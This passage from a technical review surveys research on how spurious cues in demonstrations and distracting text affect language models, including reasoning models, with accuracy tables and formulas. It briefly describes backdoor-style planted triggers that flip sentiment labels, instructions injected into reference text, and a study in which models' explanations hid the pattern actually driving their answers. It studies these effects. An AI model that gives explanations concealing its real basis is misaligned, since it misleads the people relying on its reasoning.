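An experiment with wrong labels gives better evidence that stronger models can be more susceptible. Researchers took 16 negative movie reviews, inserted the meaningless token "cf" into eight of them and relabelled those eight "positive". Given these demonstrations, GPT-3.5 labelled 30% of negative test reviews containing "cf" as positive, and GPT-4 labelled 89% of them as positive. However, only the token distinguishes the two groups of demonstrations, so a model has to use it to fit the labels. GPT-4 may just have been better at working out the rule behind them. In the tests by Tang and colleagues,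 by contrast, the sentiment of the reviews explained the labels just as well as the trigger did.

### Swapping ordinary demonstrations for adversarial ones

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They used cues that ordinary datasets already contain instead of planting their own. They prompted LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and their Alpaca versions, which were further trained to follow instructions, and compared them with RoBERTa models fine-tuned on each task. The tasks were NLI, paraphrase detection and answering questions by picking out a passage of text.

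The first comparison used ordinary demonstrations with either ordinary or adversarial test items. It measures the usual accuracy drop, which can't distinguish reliance on a cue from harder test items. The second comparison used only adversarial test items, with either ordinary or adversarial demonstrations. Because the test items were the same in both conditions, their difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy. For RoBERTa, "demonstrations" means fine-tuning data.

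To summarize each comparison in one number, they plotted every model's score with a mismatch between demonstrations and test items (y) against its score without one (x), and fitted a straight line through zero:

y = βx, with β = Σxy / Σx²

The scores are corrected for chance. A slope of 1 means the mismatch makes no difference, and a slope of 0 means it removes all above-chance performance. For a single model, β is y/x, the share of above-chance performance that the model keeps. For several models, the formula gives more weight to those with high scores. If one model falls from 80 to 72 and another from 40 to 30, the slope is 0.87, while the plain average of the two ratios is about 0.83.

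In the first comparison, the prompted models' slopes were significantly closer to 1 than RoBERTa's, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA. In the second, the slopes of almost all the prompted models moved even closer to 1, while RoBERTa again did much worse with ordinary training data than with adversarial data. This suggests that much of the prompted models' original drop came from harder items.

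Weber and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance on the prompted models' accuracy and found that the type of demonstrations had no significant effect (p = 0.72). If half the runs used each type, their figures imply an average difference of about 0.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 points either side. This limits the average effect fairly tightly, but the average covers several tasks, so a harmful effect in one could cancel a helpful effect in another.

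The second comparison tests only whether a model picks up a cue from the prompt, so a slope of 1 doesn't prove that the model ignores cues. A model that learned to match words during pretraining would do equally badly on HANS with either kind of demonstration, and its slope would be 1. A model that didn't use its demonstrations would also have a slope of 1.

The contrast with RoBERTa also exaggerates the advantage of prompting, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. RoBERTa learned from thousands of examples and the prompted models from about five. For the adversarial condition, RoBERTa was trained on 70% of the adversarial items, mixed with ordinary data, and tested on the rest. With HANS, this could teach it the templates used to generate the items. Some of RoBERTa's gain from adversarial data may therefore reflect how much it learned from that data, rather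 than how badly the ordinary data misled it.

### Strong cues and weak cues

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the cues they tested differ so much in strength. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. According to the counts by McCoy and colleagues, only 2,419 of them have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. If a tester draws five demonstrations at random, there is about a 3% chance that even one of them has full overlap. In the other 97% of prompts, the demonstrations can't teach the full-overlap rule, because they contain no example of it. They can still show that entailed pairs share somewhat more words on average, but five pairs are very weak evidence of that. A fine-tuned RoBERTa sees all 2,419 examples. (This also makes it unlikely that overlap in the demonstrations caused the extra "entailment" answers that Yuan and colleagues saw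 with few-shot prompts.)

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, put the trigger in every demonstration with the target label, in exactly the same words as in the test item. Their prompts also had no instruction, only a format such as "Review:" followed by "Sentiment:". Weber and colleagues wrapped each item in an instruction that explained the task, which could make a model less likely to pick up some other rule. The two studies also used different models. Neither compared a planted cue with a natural one on the same model with the same instructions, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes.

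A natural cue can also be strong if it occurs in most of the demonstrations. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this with sentiment words in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They edited movie reviews to reverse the sentiment and updated the labels to match, so every demonstration, edited or not, had a correct label. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an instruction to do sentiment analysis.

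The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 15 models. For prompts with demonstrations, the figures are averages over 100 random choices of demonstrations. The Qwen3.5 models had their built-in reasoning switched off.

| Model | Ordinary items, ordinary demonstrations | Ordinary items, edited demonstrations | Edited items, no demonstrations | Edited items, ordinary demonstrations | Edited items, edited demonstrations |
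|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Qiu and colleagues emphasize that edited demonstrations lower accuracy on ordinary items. They suggest that the edits make reversal look like part of the task, so a model reverses the sentiment of ordinary reviews too. In a control that supports this, they replaced all the demonstration texts with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", and Llama 2 7B still scored 85.6% on ordinary items. Losing useful demonstrations therefore explains only about a third of the model's 43-point drop with edited demonstrations.

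The results for edited items seem even more important for prompt writers. Ordinary demonstrations lowered accuracy on edited items for 11 of the 15 models, compared with using no demonstrations. Llama 2 7B could handle sentences like "I can't say that this film is wonderful" until the prompt included 32 ordinary reviews, in which a word like "wonderful" nearly always goes with "positive". Its accuracy then fell to about chance. Weber and colleagues made the same kind of swap, testing adversarial items with either ordinary or adversarial demonstrations, but here the swap changed accuracy by 41 points.

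Larger models seem more robust in this test, at least in the newest families, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues reported. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since with edited demonstrations Llama 2 70B scored 87.6% on ordinary items while the 13B model scored 97.3%. The test set is also small. The scores without demonstrations all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 110, so each item is worth almost a percentage point.

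### Demonstrations built from HANS

Demonstrations taken from an adversarial set can also provide a strong but natural cue. Researchers tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with six sentence types from HANS. In one type, the hypothesis is a clause that follows a verb in the premise. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't entail "The tourists shouted".

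Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Eight were of the chosen sentence type and all had the same label, while the other eight were ordinary NLI pairs with the opposite label, so sentence type perfectly predicted the label within the prompt. The test set had 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs of the chosen type, so sentence type did not predict the label there.

The effect depended on the sentence type. On pairs with a verb like "believed", GPT-4 scored 58% without demonstrations, and its accuracy on the two labels differed by 84 points. After demonstrations that linked this sentence type to non-entailment, it scored 51% and the gap grew to 98 points, so it was giving nearly every pair the same label. Most of this bias was present before the demonstrations.

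On pairs that differ by an adverb, such as "Hopefully the presidents introduced the doctors", the same kind of demonstrations reduced GPT-4's gap from 29 points to 5. A planted cue can help because each demonstration also shows the correct answer for a difficult construction. Eight examples in which "hopefully" blocks the inference may teach a model what "hopefully" means, as well as suggesting that all such pairs are non-entailments. This design doesn't separate the two effects, but a meaningless trigger avoids the problem because it has no meaning for the model to learn.

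### When two rules fit the demonstrations equally well

In many prompts, the demonstrations don't show which feature the writer had in mind. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studies such prompts. In one, every text labelled 1 is a positive movie review and every text labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The tester finds out which one the model uses by giving it positive restaurant reviews and negative movie reviews.

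Let h₁ be the feature that the dataset's own labels record, such as sentiment, and h₂ the alternative, such as topic. They agree on all 16 demonstrations and disagree on all 1,200 test items. The share of test items on which the model's answer matches a feature is the accuracy on that feature, and

accuracy on h₁ + accuracy on h₂ = 1

because each answer must match exactly one of them. A score of 50% means that the model has no overall preference, or that it is guessing.

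They tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which had only been pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions. Both followed sentiment far more often than alternatives such as the length of the review or whether it contained the word "food". The models differed on MNLI, and the table shows how often each followed the alternative feature instead of entailment.

| Alternative feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
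|---|---|---|
| Source of the text (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Some of davinci's answers may not be errors. The prompts had no instructions and used 0 and 1 as labels, so a person could also have decided that the task was to tell government documents from fiction. The test measures which of the rules that fit the examples a model prefers, and a preference for entailment is useful only because most people who use MNLI want entailment. Text-davinci-002 may prefer entailment because its instruction training included similar tasks.

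The results also show why one planted cue can be harmless and another harmful. A model with a strong bias toward sentiment may ignore punctuation even when the punctuation perfectly predicts the label. The same cue is more likely to affect predictions on a task where the model has no such bias or where the intended rule is difficult for it. A tester who plants only one kind of cue on one task therefore can't conclude much about demonstrations in general.

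The cue can be the position of an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the right one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions where it was wrong. The demonstrations included sound reasoning for each answer, which the models could have followed instead. Their explanations supported the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Because this cue adds no text, there is no risk that an insertion has changed an item's meaning.

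### How often the cue appears

A cue can be rare in a prompt and still predict the label perfectly. Tang and colleagues used eight demonstrations and varied how many had the trigger. Every demonstration with the trigger had the target label, and accuracy dropped more when the trigger appeared in one demonstration than when it appeared in four. Repeating the trigger several times within a demonstration increased the drop. Using more demonstrations in total, up to eight, generally reduced it.

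Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that one demonstration can mislead a model even when the others contradict it. In one task, the model has to work out what an unknown operator does. Suppose seven demonstrations fit addition, such as "2 ? 5 = 7", and one fits multiplication, such as "3 ? 4 = 12". A model that follows the majority should answer 8 to "2 ? 6", and one that follows the multiplication example would answer 12.

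They tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across their tasks, and by as much as 58 points on the operator task. When the corrupted demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B.

The corrupted demonstration is wrong, so this tests how models handle conflicting evidence rather than a spurious cue. Still, it suggests that small models don't just count how many demonstrations support each rule. Jiao and colleagues also found traces of both rules in the models' middle layers, but a clear preference in the output emerged only in the late layers. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, improved performance by more than 10%.

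Breaking the cue in some demonstrations helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Si and colleagues replaced half of their 16 demonstrations with ones where the two features disagreed and the label followed the intended feature, so that the alternative feature predicted the label no better than chance. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature on 68.5% of test items, up from 59.1%. For davinci, the figure rose from 39.5% to 52.4%, which is close to chance, so the model may have stopped relying on the alternative feature without learning to use the intended one.

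### Where the cue appears

The cue's position within each example matters, as does the position in the prompt of the examples that contain it. Tang and colleagues found the largest drop on SST2 when the trigger was at the end of the text and the smallest when its position was random. A fixed position probably makes the pattern easier to detect, which may also explain why "##" caused smaller drops in the copying task, where its position varied.

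The results from Qiu and colleagues suggest that the last demonstrations, which are closest to the question, matter most for one model but not for others. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews when 24 of the 32 demonstrations were edited.

| Position of the edited demonstrations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 89.8% |
| Middle 24 | 74.8% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
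| Last 24 | 77.6% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| Random | 88.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B did worst when the edited demonstrations came first, even though the last eight were then all ordinary. Small differences in this table don't mean much, because Llama 2 7B scored 80.3% in the main experiment with 24 edited demonstrations in random positions, 8 points below its score here in what should be the same condition. A tester measuring a cue's effect should shuffle the demonstrations many times and report the average, because a single order could make the effect look much larger or smaller.

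### Training a model to ignore cues in its demonstrations

In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can learn to discount a cue that its examples support. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, rather than testing existing language models. Its training data were long sequences of labelled images, each followed by a new image to label. The main task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the examples, 90% of the birds appeared against the matching background, water or land, so the background was a cue to the label.

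With the usual training method, the model memorized the task. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was about the same with 512 examples as with two, so it was not using them. The researchers fixed this with two changes. They shuffled the numbers that represent each image, using a different order for each sequence, so that there was no fixed rule to memorize. They also chose the images the model had to label so that background and bird type were unrelated. The model could then do well only by learning from the examples without relying on the background. On this task, it beat two standard training methods, one of them designed to resist misleading cues, at almost every number of examples.

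The model had learned something quite narrow. When Harutyunyan and colleagues made the background signal much stronger, the model got every bird on a matching background right and every other bird wrong. Training on many artificial tasks with different cues produced a model that resisted cues in categories it had never seen and also worked on the original bird images. But this model also failed when the background signal was strong enough.

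The result suggests that how easily a model can read a cue matters separately from how well the cue predicts the label. In the original images, a simple classifier could read the background from the model's input only about 65% of the time, against 95% for the type of bird. In the strengthened version, it could read the background every time. The cue predicted the label equally well in both versions' examples, but the model avoided relying on it only when it was hard to read. A sentence repeated word for word at the end of each review is very easy to read, while detecting word overlap requires comparing two sentences. That may be another reason planted triggers mislead models more than the cues in ordinary demonstrations do.

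## Testing reasoning models with distracting material

A reasoning model writes long reasoning before its answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for any. This weakens the contrast between direct and chain-of-thought prompts. It also makes the length of the reasoning a test condition, since a model may get an item right after a few words of reasoning and wrong after a few thousand. Most tests of these models add distractors, which can cause errors even when the model isn't following any cue.

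### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Models sometimes reason even when a prompt asks for only the final answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, 29 open-weight models answered the same questions in three ways. They reasoned step by step, responded to a request for only the final answer, or completed an answer that the researchers had begun, with their output cut off after 16 tokens. Only the third method, the forced answer, leaves no room for reasoning.

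On each of two mathematics benchmarks, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of those contained at least one reasoning step. This can hide most of the benefit of chain of thought. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. If long requested answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones score like forced answers, then

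gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, which predicts a gain of 3.4 points.

The larger worry with adversarial sets is that w, the share of items on which the model reasons, may differ between the two sets. The models reasoned more often on questions that other models found hard, and adversarial items are often harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% when it can't reason, and from 80% to 70% when it always does. If it reasons on a random 20% of the original items and 50% of the adversarial ones, its measured accuracy falls from 64% to 55%. That 9-point drop is smaller than both the 20-point drop without reasoning and the 10-point drop with it.

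Demonstrations also change w. On grade-school mathematics, five examples that showed only the answers cut w from 44% to 4%. These examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models answered on request, but raised it by 2.9 points when the researchers forced the answers. Some of the harm that Yuan and colleagues found from demonstrations could therefore come from lost reasoning rather than from a cue.

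Forcing is imperfect because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change the answer for other reasons. The flagship models of three leading developers also no longer let users switch reasoning off. For those models, comparing different amounts of reasoning is often more practical than comparing reasoning with none.

### Two ways to vary the length of reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models from 2025: three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three open-weight ones (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). They varied the length of reasoning in two ways.

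In the controlled setup, the researchers gave the model a budget of reasoning tokens in the prompt and told it to use all of them. For the OpenAI models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger budgets produced longer reasoning, though not in proportion. In the natural setup, the researchers set no budget. They sampled five answers per question, ranked them by length, and compared the set of shortest answers, one per question, with the set of longest answers. Every question appears once at each rank, so long answers can't look worse just because hard questions lead to more writing.

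The natural setup still can't show that length causes errors, since a model that gets confused on one attempt may write more as a result. The controlled setup is closer to an experiment, but telling a model to use every token may suggest that an easy question is hard. Gema and colleagues also tried telling the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget, and the Claude models still became less accurate with longer reasoning on questions with mathematical distractors.

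### Counting questions with distractors

The main distractor test uses very easy questions whose answer is always 2. A prompt begins with something like "You have an apple and an orange", then adds one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The distractors are either statements with numbers and probabilities or snippets of Python code, with 2,500 questions for each type.

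| Model | Mathematical distractors | Python distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with longer reasoning | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled setup |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural setup | Little change |
| o3 | Nearly perfect at every length in the controlled setup | Improved with longer reasoning in the controlled setup |

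The other two Claude models also got worse in the controlled setup. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved on the mathematical distractors when the prompt gave them some reasoning instead of none, but in the natural setup their longest answers were less accurate than their shortest. DeepSeek-R1's 40-point fall is the most striking figure, but since it didn't appear in the controlled setup, the long answers may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. The Claude results are better evidence that longer reasoning itself can do harm. It isn't a general rule, though, because o3 improved on the Python questions. (Even then, it remained less accurate than Opus 4.)

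These questions also favour short reasoning by design. The obvious answer is always right and most models start near 100% accuracy, so longer reasoning can hardly improve it.

Distractors seem to reduce accuracy most when they look like part of the problem. When Gema and colleagues used statements about cognitive biases or philosophy instead, accuracy never fell by more than about 2 points. When a model's reasoning went wrong, it had often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

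One version of the test imitates famous puzzles, so its questions contain a spurious cue rather than just irrelevant text. For example, one question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% probability that some of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The familiar wording usually comes with a difficult calculation, and Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 named the birthday paradox in their reasoning and tried to apply its solution. Adding distractors raised accuracy on these questions, especially for o3, probably because the extra text weakened the cue by making the puzzles harder to recognise.

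### Spurious features in a prediction task

Gema and colleagues also asked the models to predict 500 students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study hours are the best predictor by far, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. They measured error as

RMSE = √(Σ(predicted grade − real grade)² / n)

so a higher value is worse. Without demonstrations, the error of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini grew as the reasoning budget rose, while Qwen3-32B's shrank. The correlations between Opus 4's predictions and each feature suggest why. With no reasoning, its predictions mostly followed study hours. With more reasoning, they shifted towards sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little in this data.

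Demonstrations largely fixed this. With 8 or 16 examples of students and their real grades, every model's error fell, and longer reasoning no longer increased it, except for o3-mini. The models' reasoning suggests they looked for the most similar students among the examples and used those students' grades as a guide.

Two older tests with misleading demonstrations no longer caused much trouble for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which were mostly near-perfect on both, whatever the length of reasoning. In one, a betting task described by McKenzie and colleagues, every good bet in the demonstrations happened to win. The other shows many algebra problems with the same answer and then asks one with a different answer. Models may have become better at these tasks, but the tasks had also been public for about two years, so the training data may have included them.

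Accuracy was also flat on GSM-IC, a set of grade-school math problems with irrelevant sentences added. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so this test provides little evidence about accuracy when reasoning gets long.

### Distractors from documents and conversations

Search results and long conversations routinely contain distractors. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, simulated this by adding three types of distractor to 11 datasets: a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The datasets cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The table shows average scores for five of the seven models tested. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a small model trained on R1's output.

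| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise a performance drop of up to 80%. This is a relative drop, and it belongs to the weakest model in the table. It also depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

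H = 11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁)

A single score near zero pulls this average down sharply. With hard negatives, the 8B model scored 0.8% on one tool-use test, and that score alone accounts for most of the sum. The drops are still large with an ordinary average. The 8B model's average score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's relative drop is 29% instead of 38%.

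The worst results came from answering questions using documents. When the distractor was a hard negative, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 33% on one such dataset and from 87% to 37% on another. A made-up document that resembles the question may seem to support a different answer, and a model that relies on it has misjudged the evidence rather than failed to ignore irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the answer, but that filter does not check whether the remaining ones contradict it.

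In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0% to 90.0% with a random document and to 60.5% with hard negatives. Yet they cite the fall to 60.5% as evidence that random distractors undermine alignment.

On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, hard negatives didn't consistently lower scores more than random text did. A random document lowered every model's score, by 6 to 23 points. Hard negatives lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b by less than the random document did, but they lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 35 points. The set has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than 3 points.

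When distractors were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues grouped the distractors by their similarity to the question and found that more similar ones led to more reasoning tokens and more errors. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers, so the models weren't writing more just because they had more to read. However, similar distractors could lengthen the reasoning and cause errors separately, so these results don't show that cutting the reasoning short would restore accuracy.

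Training can help. Lee and colleagues rewarded models both for answering correctly and for picking out the useful information in a prompt full of distractors. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, rewarding only right answers raised the average score from 35.7 to 38.1. Rewarding both raised it to about 45, based on the 11 individual scores, though the paper reports an average of 55.5, which doesn't match them.

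### Distractors in mathematics problems

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner comparison for mathematics in *SWEET*. They had GPT-5.4-mini add irrelevant conditions to problems from five benchmarks, as in GSM-NoOp, and tested five open-weight reasoning models. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, before any editing.

| Benchmark | Qwen 32B, original → distractor | Llama 8B, original → distractor |
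|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 87.5 → 80.1 | 73.5 → 58.1 |
| MATH-500 | 85.8 → 79.8 | 78.9 → 59.5 |
| AMC | 77.2 → 67.7 | 63.0 → 47.2 |
| Gaokao | 71.9 → 62.3 | 61.0 → 46.8 |
| AIME | 54.4 → 42.2 | 23.3 → 18.9 |
| Average | 75.4 → 66.4 | 60.0 → 46.1 |

Fu and colleagues describe two patterns in the errors. In over-integration, a model uses the irrelevant condition in its solution. In overthinking, it keeps rechecking, revising or abandoning correct steps. In the baker problem described earlier, a model might over-integrate by subtracting the three smaller loaves from 21, or overthink by reaching 21 and then repeatedly rechecking it.

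To reduce these errors, they edited the models' weights. They started with up to 20 pairs of problems in which a model solved the original but failed with the distractor, and compared its internal activations on the two versions. This gave a direction d, a vector of length 1, that represents the distractor's effect. For selected parts of the network, they replaced the output weights W with

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

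where I is the identity matrix. The edited part can no longer add anything along d, and the rest of its output stays the same.

They did this for two directions. The first was meant to capture over-integration. To find it, they fed the model identical reasoning text after each version of the problem and looked at the words where its predictions differed most. The second, meant to capture overthinking, compared averages over two complete solutions that the model wrote separately. Editing both directions raised average accuracy on distractor problems from 66.4% to 75.7% for the 32B model and from 46.1% to 61.5% for the 8B model. Across all five models, average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5%.

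An edited model might ignore relevant information as well as distractions. That would lower its scores on the original problems, where most of the information is needed, but average accuracy there rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. Some scores did fall, including the 8B model's on GSM-Symbolic, which dropped from 73.5% to 71.3%.

To check whether the edits had changed the intended behaviour, Fu and colleagues had another language model compare solutions from before and after editing, without telling it which was which. The model rated 53% of the edited solutions as having less over-integration and 3% as having more. They also compared the edits with four methods that target only overthinking. Three of these raised accuracy on distractor problems to between 62.4% and 62.7%, so curbing overthinking alone can give about three-quarters of the improvement from editing. The fourth, which asks for very brief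 drafts, lowered accuracy on both kinds of problem.

Some of that benefit may come from the test's limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. If a distractor makes a model write until it reaches the limit, the answer will usually count as wrong even if the distractor never misled the model. Testers should therefore report how many answers hit the limit on each set, as they should for unreadable answers.

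Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for where inside a model an irrelevant clause causes errors. They divided solving a word problem into four stages and traced the failure to the second, where the model plans which operations to perform. The later stages fill in the numbers and calculate. This fits over-integration well, since a model that plans an unnecessary subtraction can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer.

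The number of distractors can have little effect on some models. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-14B's accuracy on mathematics fell only from 92.5% with one distractor to 91.0% with 50, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 96.5% with one to 90.5% with 20 and 80.0% with 50. The distractors' similarity to the question had a clearer effect, as accuracy was 88% with dissimilar distractors and 80% with similar ones.

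### Why demonstrations can hurt reasoning models

A worked solution to a similar problem can act like a distractor. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models demonstrations consisting of full solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, to the questions most similar to the test question. On AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, the drops were 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. Poor examples can't easily explain these drops, because R1 is a strong model and two of the five models tested had been trained on its reasoning.

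Wang, Liang and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that a model treats the demonstration and the question as the same problem and copies steps from one to the other. In their example, both problems involve the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to 18. The question was about divisibility by 22, and they count this step as a mistake.

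The example isn't very convincing, because the copied idea was correct. If the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once, its digits sum to 36. For divisibility by 11, the sums of the digits in odd and even positions must differ by a multiple of 11, and since the two sums total 36, that difference must also be even. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four of these digits can't add up to more than 26. Both sums must therefore be 18, although the model still had to make the last digit even.

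The second explanation, which has a better example, is that a model fails to adapt a useful method. The demonstration lists pairs of neighbours to rule out any two that are adjacent. The question is about people choosing chairs in a row, where nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. The model should have ruled out choosing any three consecutive chairs, but it ruled out choosing any two.

A simple remedy is to let the model reason with the demonstrations in view, then remove them and have it answer from the question and its own reasoning. This recovered only some of the accuracy lost to the demonstrations. A longer procedure worked better, in which the model compares the demonstration problem with the question, writes down which methods should carry over, and then solves the question without seeing the demonstration's solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME 2025 with this procedure and 34%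 when it answered directly.

These results seem to conflict with the grades task, where demonstrations helped. The difference is probably due to what the demonstrations provide. The examples of students contained evidence about which features predict grades, and the models had no other source for it. A capable model can already approach a competition problem without examples, so someone else's solution adds little information and a lot of similar-looking text. Long solutions also make the prompt much longer, so unrelated solutions of the same length would be a useful control.

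### Results for newer models

The newest models with clear results on distractor tests include GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best of them lose little accuracy on average. No such tests of GPT-6 or Gemini 4 seem to be available yet.

*QMFOL* (2026) tests logical deduction with up to 20 irrelevant rules added. Each score below comes from 576 tasks.

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
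|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.3% |

To separate the effect of distraction from that of length, a control used a longer prompt with no distracting rules. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% on it, almost the same as on the short prompt. The two strongest models scored so close to 100% that the test reveals little about how they would cope with distractors in harder problems.

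Grade-school problems have also become too easy for this kind of test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant context to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, an older small model.

More accurate models don't always lose fewer points when a question contains distracting material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the models that reasoned by default lost no fewer points than the others. Because their accuracy was higher to begin with, they lost a smaller share of it.

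Whether reasoning helps can also depend on the size of the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests models with distracting instructions placed inside reference text, which the model should treat as text and not obey. Switching reasoning on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, while some larger models improved. In tests with images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning versions generally mentioned distractors more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

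Even with recent models, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They switched reasoning off where they could and used the lowest reasoning setting elsewhere. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's changed by 0.2 points on three benchmarks but fell by 5.9 on the fourth, a test of factual recall.

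They sampled 20 answers to each question with the made-up words and 20 without, and calculated

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

where Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question i and N is the number of questions. Gains and losses can't cancel in this measure as they do in an average. Random variation between samples would also raise it, so they estimated how large it would be if the words had no effect and subtracted that.

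On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but it fell by 26 points on the 10% of questions where the distracting words did the most harm. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 10 points on its own worst 10%. The drops on individual questions had an average correlation of zero between models, so testers can't reuse one model's list of fragile questions for another.

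More reasoning partly reduced the instability here, but it made the Claude models worse on the counting questions. Made-up words contain nothing a model could use in a solution, so there is little to mislead it when it reasons for longer.

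## Deciding whether a drop shows reliance on a cue

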